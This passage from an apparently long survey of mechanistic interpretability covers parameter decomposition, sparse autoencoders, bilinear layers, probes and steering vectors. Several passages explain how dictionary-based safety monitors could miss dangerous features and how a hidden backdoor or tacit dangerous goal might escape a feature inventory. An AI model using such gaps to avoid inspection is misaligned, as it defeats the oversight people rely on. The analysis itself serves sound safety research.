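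A combination of neurons can also have structure that the individual neurons lack, even if the combination is not arbitrary. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B write to circles that represent the last digit of a sum. Describing each neuron separately would not be enough to explain the addition, because the digit depends on where their combined output falls on those circles. Here the neuron basis gives researchers a reliable list of neurons to study, but they still have to discover the geometry.

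The descriptions may also not hold outside ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. These tests could also help find hidden combinations. A network can safely use "French and legal" to mean poetry only while French legal text is rare, so such a code would cause visible errors on unusual text.

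Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks have superposition in the residual stream but not among neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much interference and the stream has a greater need for compression. Linsefors also points to a method that splits weights into components without assuming that neurons are the right units. It yielded fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

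### Splitting the weights

That method belongs to a family called parameter decomposition. These methods start from the weights and look for simple pieces that add up to them, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. They assume that the network is modular, meaning that different parts of the weights do different work on different inputs, but they don't require a list of features.

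The pieces are usually matrices of rank one. A rank-one piece takes the weighted sum of its input along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, and the inputs help determine which to use. Suppose W copies a two-number activation. One way to split W is into a piece that copies the first entry and a piece that copies the second. Another is into a piece that copies the component along (1, 1) and a piece that copies the component along (1, −1). Both pairs add up to W. If the network's only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the split by entries needs one piece for each input, while the diagonal split needs two, because (1, 0), for example, is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Parameter decomposition therefore favors the split by entries. It would favor the diagonal split if the inputs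 were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They trained components to add up to the network's weights, to reproduce its output with only a few components on each input, and to be simple. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models.

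In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one pieces and trained a separate network to predict each piece's importance, from 0 to 1, on each token. They checked the predictions by randomly weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces. Researchers applied this version to toy models and to one layer of GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a full language model. Their method, VPD, also weakens the unimportant pieces in the most damaging way it can find. To see why random checks may not be enough, suppose that one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so they might both look unimportant, but deleting only one changes the output by 5. An importance of 0 is supposed to mean that any combination of deletions is harmless.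 The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- Adversarial reconstruction: the change in the model's predictions when unimportant pieces are weakened as harmfully as possible. A piece with importance 0.3 may keep anything from 30 to 100 per cent of its strength.
- Stochastic reconstruction: the same change under random weakening.
- Importance minimality: the total importance of all pieces, each raised to a power p.
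- Frequency minimality: an extra penalty on pieces that the network needs often.
- Weight difference: the squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the real weights.

The frequency term discourages a piece from combining two unrelated jobs. A piece that is fully important on n tokens gets a penalty of n · log₂(1 + n). If one piece does two jobs on four tokens each, the penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. If two separate pieces do those jobs, the total penalty is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19. With importance minimality alone, the penalty would be 8 in both cases.

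### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, then decomposed all its weight matrices except the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces were used overall, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. Even including those in the attention layers, there were fewer pieces than the 12,288 neurons in the MLP blocks. This fits Linsefors's argument, but the loss penalises using many pieces, which could also have kept the number down.

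The best results concern attention layers, which have no neurons to study. Pieces often span several attention heads and interact in ways that a study of single heads would miss. For example, one piece that responds to some forms of "to be" interacts with another to detect phrases such as "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected.

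However, the decomposition leaves out much of what the model does. Keeping only the pieces with any importance on each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had already reached about 12 per cent of the way through training. The importance scores also fail under strong attacks. A 20-step search for the most harmful way to weaken the unimportant pieces produced predictions with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's (0 means identical), and a 160-step search raised this to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a jump of this size means that whether a piece counts as "unimportant" depends heavily on how many steps the search runs.

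Non-additive features don't make the split itself any harder. The earlier unit's weights, (3, 1), can be split into (3, 0) and (0, 1). When only a is present, only the first piece contributes, and when only b is present, only the second does. When both are present, the activation is (−1, −1), so the pieces contribute −3 and −1, which add up to the correct total of −4.

If we name the pieces "adds 3 for a" and "adds 1 for b", we will wrongly predict 4 when a and b occur together. To avoid this, we have to notice that each piece then receives a negative input, and treat its response to negative input as a separate role. Bushnaq and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Some of their pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Parameter decomposition can find pieces without assuming that features add, but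 researchers still label those pieces from the texts that activate them.

### Reaching larger models brings features back

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a more recent method, ASPD, to larger models. It decomposes single weight matrices in models up to Qwen-3-8B and all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. ASPD jointly learns rank-one pieces of a matrix and a dictionary of activation features, and each piece is active exactly when its matching feature is. The loss has one term for reproducing the matrix's output, one for reconstructing the activations from the dictionary, and one for sparsity. A fixed limit on the number of active features can replace the sparsity term.

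Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD by showing a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.2. For one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20. For one in Qwen-3-8B, the scores were 0.57 and 0.22. Deleting ASPD pieces from the Qwen matrix changed a chosen feature 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random pieces did, whereas deleting VPD pieces was no more selective than deleting random ones.

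The comparison is somewhat unfair to VPD, because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole model at once. But VPD also performed poorly on the larger models when Cao and colleagues trained it with a direct signal from the matrix's own output.

Cao and colleagues used ASPD to recover much of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model has to detect that "John" is repeated and choose "Mary". ASPD found pieces that detect repeated names and pass this information to a later attention head, which steers the model away from the repeated name. Deleting one pair of pieces from the weights largely removed that head's attention pattern.

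ASPD gets its advantage by partly reintroducing the assumption of linear features, which parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid. Its dictionary works like a sparse autoencoder, so if activations aren't sums of features, the rule that determines when each piece is active will be wrong wherever a sparse autoencoder would be. Parameter decomposition without such a dictionary has so far worked well only on the four-layer model. Nobody has shown whether its trouble with larger models comes from how researchers train it or from a lack of modular structure in those models.

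### Layers whose interactions are exact

Neurons and rank-one pieces both leave the MLP block's nonlinear function in place. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study networks without one. A bilinear neuron is a gated neuron with the SiLU removed, so its activation is a product of two weighted sums:

(g · h) × (u · h)

Multiplying this out gives a fixed number for every pair of entries in h. The same is true of anything a later unit reads from the layer. If the unit reads along a direction r, the layer's contribution to its input is

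Σ Qᵢⱼ hᵢhⱼ

where each Qᵢⱼ comes from the weights alone. The formula is exact for every input.

A bilinear layer suits features that interact. If the layer's input is a sum of features, every pair of features has a fixed interaction weight, given in the table Q. Unlike a connection through an ordinary MLP block, a connection through a bilinear layer changes only with the strengths of the other features, and the weights give the size of each effect.

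A bilinear layer can make the non-additive code additive. Take one neuron with g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and output vector (2, 2). It computes h₁ × h₂, which is 0 unless both features are present. When both are present, h₁ × h₂ = (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the neuron adds (2, 2) to (−1, −1) and the stream becomes (1, 1), which makes the code additive. A researcher could see from the weights that this layer responds only to the product of the two entries, and what it adds in response. But to recognise that this makes the code additive, the researcher would have to know which activations stand for a, b and both.

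A real table is much too large to read entry by entry. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, there are about 8.4 million distinct pairs for every direction r. Pearce and colleagues simplify each table with an eigendecomposition, which rewrites it as a weighted sum of squares. For example,

h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)²

If only a few of the squares have large coefficients, a researcher can study a few directions and ignore the rest. Pearce and colleagues found that this was often true in image classifiers and in a small language model. In classifiers of handwritten digits, the main directions looked like recognisable strokes, and the researchers could use them to design, without any data, images that fooled the network. In the language model, they found a circuit that handles negated sentiment, as in "not good". But they described the layer's inputs and outputs using sparse autoencoder features,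 so this part of the analysis assumed that features add.

The main drawback is that the network has to have bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that such layers perform competitively, but models such as Qwen3.6 keep the SiLU, and a bilinear approximation to an existing gated neuron is poor where it matters most. The approximation replaces SiLU(z) with z/2, which is accurate only near zero. For z = 0.2 it gives 0.10 and the true value is 0.11, but for z = 4 it gives 2 instead of 3.93, and for z = −4 it gives −2 instead of −0.07. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active, which is often when the gate is far from zero. Fitting a different quadratic formula to the inputs a neuron usually receives would reduce the error, but the result would then depend on the choice of texts as well as on the weights.

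Depth makes even a network of bilinear layers hard to interpret. One layer can multiply pairs of its input entries, and the next can multiply those products together, so the maximum number of factors in a product doubles with every layer. Ignoring attention and rescaling, the residual stream after ten layers can depend on products of up to 1,024 factors. Each layer still has an exact table of pairs, but combining the tables into a readable account of the whole network requires some way to tell which products matter.

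## Finding features with learned dictionaries

ASPD and the analysis of bilinear layers both started from a network's weights but relied on sparse autoencoders, or something very similar, to interpret them. These dictionaries are popular because researchers can train them on ordinary text without labels, so they can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. But an autoencoder describes every activation with the same formula, and it distorts or misses features that don't fit.

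### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general form that covers the common versions:

- encoder: z = σ(E(h − c) + b)
- decoder: ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …
- loss: |h − ĥ|² + S(z)

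Here E is a table of weights, b and c are constants, the d's are the dictionary vectors, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and S penalises using too many entries. With dictionary vectors for "French" and "legal text", the toy activation (1, 2, 0) gets strengths 1 and 2.

The versions differ mainly in σ and S. The simplest uses ReLU and penalises the sum of the strengths. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number that are not zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest strengths, so it needs no penalty.

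The decoder builds in both of Olah's conditions. It is a sum, so features that occur together must contribute separate vectors that add. Each term is a strength times a fixed vector, so a feature that gets stronger can only contribute a longer vector in the same direction. The constant c is the baseline. The June 2026 paper *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* still uses this decoder.

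The encoder adds another requirement. Before σ acts, each strength is a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an entry can therefore represent a feature cleanly only if a flat boundary separates the activations that have the feature from those that don't. Researchers could find better strengths with a slower search that considers all the entries together. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they keep the encoder simple so that it resembles operations available to the model.

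Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. Yao and colleagues note that mixing the dictionary vectors and unmixing the strengths to match leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. A penalty on each separate strength rules out most of these mixtures. But according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no objective based on rebuilding can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The researcher also chooses the number of dictionary entries, which may not match the number of features in the network.

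### A circle in seven pieces

Suppose we train a dictionary on the toy circle of days, with every day at full strength. The vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough to rebuild all seven days exactly. Each axis needs two vectors because strengths can't be negative. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), is 0.62 times the first vector plus 0.78 times the third. This dictionary uses nearly two entries per day on average.

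A dictionary with one vector for each day has a lower loss. The entry for Tuesday reads 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and less than zero on the other days. With a threshold of 0.7, it is active only on Tuesday. This dictionary also rebuilds every day exactly, using one entry at a time.

This looks like a complete success because the error is zero, the code is as sparse as possible, and each entry has an obvious label. A researcher would report seven features and might never notice the circle, because the list doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That order can be recovered only from the angles between the dictionary vectors.

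The seven entries also fail for points between the days. A point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday reads 0.90 on both entries, so both are active, and the rebuilt vector has a length of 1.62 instead of 1. Training could fix this by adding seven entries for the midpoints and raising the threshold, and a larger dictionary could add the quarter points. The number of entries then measures how finely the dictionary divides the circle and is weak evidence of how many features the network has.

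Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for this in practice in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In their terms, a dictionary "captures" a curved feature if a small, fixed group of entries covers the whole shape, as the four vectors do. It "shatters" the feature if separate entries cover separate regions, as the seven do. "Dilution" is in between, with many redundant entries that overlap. On artificial data made from circles, spheres, helices and other known shapes, the same kind of autoencoder went from shattering to capture to dilution as they allowed more entries to be active at once.

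They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the ones that explained at least 85 per cent of the variance. None had a compact group of entries dedicated to the curved features they tested, and the usual result was dilution. For the calendar-year feature, most dictionaries had some entries that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, different entries dominated near different days.

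Bhalla and colleagues argue that an autoencoder that rebuilds activations well must have preserved their geometry. The problem, in their view, is that the geometry is scattered over many entries. This could also explain why two dictionaries trained on the same model often have different entries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle among them.

Researchers can try to group the entries that belong to the same shape afterwards. The study that found the circles of days and months grouped entries whose vectors point in similar directions, but this can fail because entries on opposite sides of a circle point in nearly opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active together. They fitted a model that gives each pair of entries a coupling, after accounting for how often each entry is active and for indirect links through other entries. Entries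 that jointly cover a shape have positive couplings. Entries that divide it into slices, such as one for Monday and one for Thursday, have strongly negative couplings because they are never active together.

This method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison with other ways of grouping used only three shapes, with three entries for each. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping unreliable because many entries respond to more than one thing.

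### What happens to a code that is not additive

A dictionary can also hide the fact that features don't add. In the earlier non-additive code, a alone gives (1, 0), b alone gives (0, 1), and both together give (−1, −1). A dictionary with those three vectors rebuilds every case exactly with one active entry, so one couldn't tell from the loss that a and b don't add.

The labels would be wrong, though. The first entry is active when a is present without b and inactive when both are present. A researcher who looked at the texts that activate it would probably label it "a". If a were something dangerous, a monitor built on that entry would miss every case where b was also present.

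The third entry appears only if the combination is common enough. Without it, the encoder's readings for (−1, −1) are both −1, ReLU sets them to zero, and the whole activation becomes error. If the combination occurs in one text in a thousand, this adds only 0.002 to the average squared error, so training may well produce an entry for something else instead. With so many possible pairs of features, we should expect the dictionary to have entries for common combinations and leave rare ones as error.

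The onion code from the small recurrent networks causes a different mistake. It stores the sequence A, B as (1, 0.1), where a vector's length marks its token's position. A dictionary with one vector for each token rebuilds this perfectly, with A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.1. These strengths show only that B comes second, but a reader would naturally think the network is confident about A and has only a faint trace of B. A JumpReLU autoencoder with a threshold of 0.7 would delete B.

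### Dark matter

The error vector, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to express. Researchers have nicknamed it dark matter. Engels and colleagues studied it in 329 existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they used 150,000 activations to fit the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the activation, then tested the map on 97,000 others. They summarise the predictable share of the error as about half, but it ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders.

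A linear map can predict the error if the error comes from ordinary features that the dictionary is missing. If the dictionary has no entry for "poetry", and poetry has the direction (0, 0, 1), the error is the activation's third coordinate, which a linear map can copy. Larger dictionaries should be missing fewer features, and a linear map did predict a smaller share of their error.

The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active entries was fixed. An autoencoder trained on this remainder left about 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the predictable part, and the entries it learned were somewhat harder to interpret. Both parts of the error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size,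 so the remainder contains something the model uses.

Linear features can also produce this remainder, because "nonlinear" here describes how the autoencoder's error depends on the activation, and the autoencoder is itself nonlinear. For example, suppose a feature is perfectly linear and its dictionary entry activates only above a threshold of 0.7. When the feature has strength 1, the entry reconstructs it and the error is zero. At strength 0.5, the entry is inactive and the error is half the feature's vector. No linear map from activation to error fits both cases.

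In an appendix, Engels and colleagues suggest that the remainder is mostly error that the autoencoder introduces. They tested this on artificial activations that were sums of dictionary vectors, adding random noise either to the activations or to the autoencoder's output. The estimate of introduced error correlated strongly with the noise in the output (0.90) and weakly with the noise in the activations (0.14). But random noise is a crude substitute for a structured nonlinear code, so the test doesn't show where such a code would end up.

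Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They used a slower, more accurate search for the strengths, which should recover a feature that the encoder misses at strength 0.5. The search reduced the total error a little but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The dictionary vectors themselves may be slightly wrong, or the dictionary may have divided curved features into too few slices, which would produce errors like the one halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

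The predictable share doesn't prove that features are linear either. If a dictionary missed the entire plane that holds the non-additive code, the error would be the part of the activation in that plane. A linear map could copy that part exactly, even though a and b don't add. We therefore can't infer from the size of either share how often Olah's conditions fail.

### Each autoencoder finds the geometry it assumes

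In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which region of activation space can make each type of autoencoder's encoder activate a given entry. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, an entry activates only if its value is among the largest, so its region can be more flexible, roughly a range of angles. But TopK always uses the same number of entries, which suits features that all have the same number of dimensions.

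The onion code shows why the region matters. "A in first place" is at (1, 0) and "A in second place" is at (0.1, 0). A ReLU entry can be active for the first and inactive for the second. But an entry that is active for the second and inactive for the first must also be active at (0, 0), where A is absent, because (0.1, 0) lies between the other two points.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. Some clusters were too close to the origin for a flat boundary to isolate. The team scored each dictionary entry from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out one cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only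 when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose encoder measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned reference points. The encoder then assigns strengths that sum to 1, with as many non-zero strengths as the activation requires. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. It also had the most specific entries for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for types of object in the vision model DINOv2.

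The artificial tests were built to break the older designs, so they show how those designs can fail but not how often they do. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Its decoder still sums fixed vectors, and the experiments concentrated on concepts that never occur together, so they provide little evidence about whether concepts combine by addition. There is good support for the more general conclusion that if two types of autoencoder find different features in the same model, neither list is a neutral inventory of the model's features.

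### Safety by listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) raised the idea of making models safer by taking an inventory of all their features and checking that none is dangerous. A complete inventory could in principle rule out a hidden backdoor even if nobody knew its trigger.

Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis that this strategy assumes much more than the evidence supports. It requires the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because a feature without its own direction won't be on the list. It also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Successful searches for linear features support only the weak form, that some features are linear, which Smith considered well established.

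Smith doubted that a larger dictionary necessarily brings us closer to a complete list of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A large dictionary might have nine entries for the coloured shapes instead of six for the colours and shapes. At the extreme, it could have an entry for every activation in the training data, which would reconstruct them all without explaining any of them. Some entries might also make no sense on their own. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Nobody could label an entry like that by looking at the texts that activate it.

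A deeper objection is that even if every feature were linear, a network might not explicitly represent everything that drives its behaviour. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search through possible continuations favours it, and the system may not store the reasons anywhere. Bacteria act as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without any internal representation of that goal. A language model might likewise pursue a dangerous goal without having a "goal" feature for an inspector to find.

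The best reply starts from Bhalla and colleagues' point about reconstruction. If a dictionary reconstructs activations almost perfectly, its entries must capture the information in them, whatever shape the features have. A curved feature appears as several entries that each cover a slice of it, and a non-additive feature appears as a combination of entries. Inspectors can check these too. Even a tacit goal has to influence the model's behaviour through activations, so some of the steps towards it should be visible.

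This is a good reason to look, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Dictionaries are trained to reduce average error, and a feature that is active in one text in a million hardly affects the average. The features that matter most for safety may be that rare. Checking entries one at a time also fails when their meaning depends on other entries, as with the entry for "a" that is inactive whenever b is present. Similarly, every step towards a tacit goal might look harmless on its own.

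Smith accepted that dictionaries can find examples of worrying behaviour, and objected only to treating them as exhaustive. Smith later thought the essay should have said outright that the strong hypothesis was wrong. Smith also observed that the field had largely moved from using dictionaries to search for the model's true variables to using them for exploration.

### Dictionaries of shapes

If the trouble is that each entry is a single direction, an obvious repair is to make the entries larger. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each dictionary vector with a block of several directions:

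ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each D is now a small set of directions, and each z is a short list of coordinates along them. Training limits the number of active blocks but lets the coordinates inside an active block vary freely. On the toy circle, a single block with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent every day. The length of z gives how strongly a day is present, and its angle gives which day it is.

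Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes. The blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder. A good result was likely because the artificial data matched the method's assumptions exactly. Another recent design, MFA, recovered only 38 per cent, largely because it treats each activation as coming from one region of the space instead of as a sum of several parts. Changing its decoder to a sum raised its recovery to 88 per cent. If real activations are not sums of parts, the same change could make MFA worse.

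The method also gave sensible results on real networks. In InceptionV1, researchers had found a family of neurons that each detect curves at particular angles, and ordinary dictionaries had divided the angles among even more features. A single block covered all the angles. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them sixteen.

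Blocks don't require each feature to have one fixed direction, but the dictionary still adds their contributions together. They suit the circles and curves that researchers have found in language models. If two features combine non-additively, the dictionary would still need either a block for the combination or a block covering both features, whose coordinates the researcher would have to interpret.

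Bilinear autoencoders depart further from the standard design. They reconstruct a table of the products of every pair of entries in the activation, instead of the activation itself (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*). Each dictionary entry is also a table, and its strength is a weighted sum of those products. On the toy circle, h₁² + h₂² equals 1 for every day, so one dictionary entry can detect that a day is present without favouring any of them. In the non-additive code, one dictionary entry can detect the combination of a and b from the product h₁h₂, as the bilinear neuron did.

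This decoder still adds, but it adds tables of products, which causes two problems. An activation and its opposite give the same table, so the method can't distinguish them. Ordinary additive features also stop being additive. If a gives (1, 0), b gives (0, 1) and the two together give (1, 1), the product h₁h₂ is 1 in the combined table but 0 in each separate table. The dictionary needs something extra to account for that difference.

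Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the most restricted version, each entry is the square of a single weighted sum. In the middle version, an entry combines a few such squares, and in the freest it can be almost any table. The freest version rebuilt the products most accurately, and the most restricted did worst. But entries in the freest version typically spread over many dimensions, while five dimensions were enough to describe most entries in the middle version. Some of the middle version's entries were easy to recognise, including one that covered years and another that arranged uses of "de" in names on a scale running towards the English "of".

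### Choosing among decoders

Once the decoder no longer has to be a sum of fixed directions, researchers need a reason besides accuracy to prefer one alternative over another. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, allowed more to be active or made them larger. A sufficiently flexible decoder could give each activation an arbitrary code number and use it to look up the activation, which would be perfectly accurate but uninformative. A later section covers a theorem that makes a similar problem precise for interchange interventions.

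Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. The total includes which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has two directions, the equivalent choice in an ordinary dictionary, 20 of 2,000 directions, takes about 158 bits. Larger blocks need more coordinates, however, and past some size these add more bits than the larger blocks save. For DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and they beat ordinary dictionaries at every size tested.

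This is a principled way to choose, but the result depends on how much error to tolerate. Fel and colleagues set that level by degrading DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Image classification was almost unaffected when the activations kept 80 per cent of their variance, while depth estimation needed about 90 per cent. A language model has thousands of uses, so it is much less clear which task should set the standard, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on a part of the activations that most tasks don't need.

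Even within one design, training can produce different dictionaries. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Individual entries agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, although the spaces covered by the whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues suggest asking which set of entries is easiest to interpret, rather than which is the true one. But people can find a clear pattern in something the model never uses, and they have not yet deleted or changed any entries to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

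## Reading and changing single properties with probes and steering vectors

Researchers who already know which property they care about can study it without a dictionary of every feature. They can train a linear probe to read the property, add a steering vector to change it, or erase it to see what the model does without it. People often justify all three methods with the linear representation hypothesis, but each requires a different assumption. Probing requires only that the property be linearly readable. Steering requires that the same shift mean the same thing from any starting activation. Erasure requires that every trace of the property be linear, because a later layer could recover the property from a single nonlinear trace.

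One of the first two premises can hold without the other. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues stated them as separate hypotheses, one about measuring a concept with a probe and one about modifying it with a vector. Park and colleagues proved that the two fit together under a suitable definition of angle, but their proof covers only a model's last layer.

### What a failed probe shows

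The transformer trained on Othello moves shows how a low probe score can mislead. Probes scored 62 to 75 per cent at distinguishing black from white, but 99 per cent at distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece". Lee and colleagues point out that someone who had seen only the lower scores might have taken them as evidence of a nonlinear representation.

A toy version shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be 1 if the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

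colour = m × p

Suppose the network stores m and p in separate directions, and the four combinations are equally common. Colour is then uncorrelated with both m and p, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing. Even the best flat boundary gets only three of the four combinations right. Yet the activation completely determines the colour, and both of the network's features are linear. The real probes did a little better than guessing, so the real network doesn't fit this example exactly.

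A failed linear probe shows only that the researcher couldn't find a weighted sum that recovers the property, as they defined it, at that place in the network. It doesn't show that the information is absent or that the network stores it nonlinearly.

### When the probe does the work

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could get the colour from the toy Othello code, since a few neurons are enough to multiply m by p. But the probe would be computing the colour itself, so its success wouldn't show that the Othello model ever does so. The same kind of probe could detect texts that are French or legal but not both, even if the model represents "French" and "legal text" and never compares them. With enough neurons and training examples, a probe could even learn to add the two numbers in an addition problem, reading them from the model before it has begun to work out the answer.

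Linear probes also have this problem, as with the probe that detected "red" by adding up colour-shape pairs, but they can learn far fewer functions.

Researchers use several controls to check whether a probe finds the answer in the network or learns the task itself. One is to train the same kind of probe on a meaningless task, such as predicting a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. Suppose a flexible probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and random labels with 92 per cent, while a linear probe scores 95 and 60 per cent. The linear probe's result is more informative, because the flexible probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Another control is to train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how much the probe can extract from the input before the network has learned anything. A third is to measure how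 many labelled examples the probe needs, since learning the task usually takes more examples than finding the answer.

These controls help separate what the network has computed from what the probe has computed. They can't show that the network uses the information, so researchers have to change the activation to test that.

### Why a fixed vector leaves the circle

A common way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects pairs of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations:

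s = average of (h₊ − h₋)

The researcher then adds some multiple of s to the activations while the model generates text. If both of Olah's conditions hold and nothing else differs systematically between the prompts, s is the feature's vector, and adding it increases the feature's strength by the same amount in every text.

This fails when the aim is to change a feature's value instead of its strength. On the toy circle of days, the step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), so adding the same step gives (−1.28, 0.35). This point is 1.32 times as far from the centre as any real day. The nearest day is Thursday, so the step that moves Monday forward by one day moves Friday back by almost a day.

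Averaging the steps from each day to the next doesn't give a useful "one day later" vector. The seven steps go once around the circle and back to the start, so they add up to zero and their average is (0, 0).

The toy circle satisfies both composition as addition and intensity as scaling, so steering can fail even if the hypothesis in Olah's mathematical sense is true. Addition also provides a repair. If γ(θ) is the point on the circle for day θ, the researcher can subtract the old day and add the new one:

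h + γ(new) − γ(old)

This leaves every other feature unchanged, but the researcher has to know which day the activation currently represents. Rotating the plane of the circle by a seventh of a turn would also move every day to the next, and the researcher wouldn't need to know the current day, but it requires multiplying the activation by a matrix instead of adding a fixed vector.

Fixed vectors can still steer a model effectively when features are curved. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a model gave the names of months only a 5.6 per cent probability after prompts such as "The event happened in". Adding a single "month" vector raised this to 78.7 per cent. On prompts that suited weekdays, a "weekday" vector raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0 to 80.1 per cent. Each vector also worked on the other's prompts,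 though less well. This makes sense if all the months share an offset from other words, since one vector can then move an activation to the region where months are, even though no single vector can move it from each month to the next.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues used the curves they had fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's activations to move between values of a feature. Each point on a curve has a coordinate u, and s(u) is the activation at that point. The two ways of getting from a start h₀ to an end h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1, are

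- straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

As an earlier section described, moving the activation along the curve took the model's answers through the days in order, while moving it along the straight line made them jump about. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, searching for changes to the activation that would make the model's outputs shift naturally. The paths they found bent along the fitted curve, which is more convincing evidence because the search didn't assume the curve.

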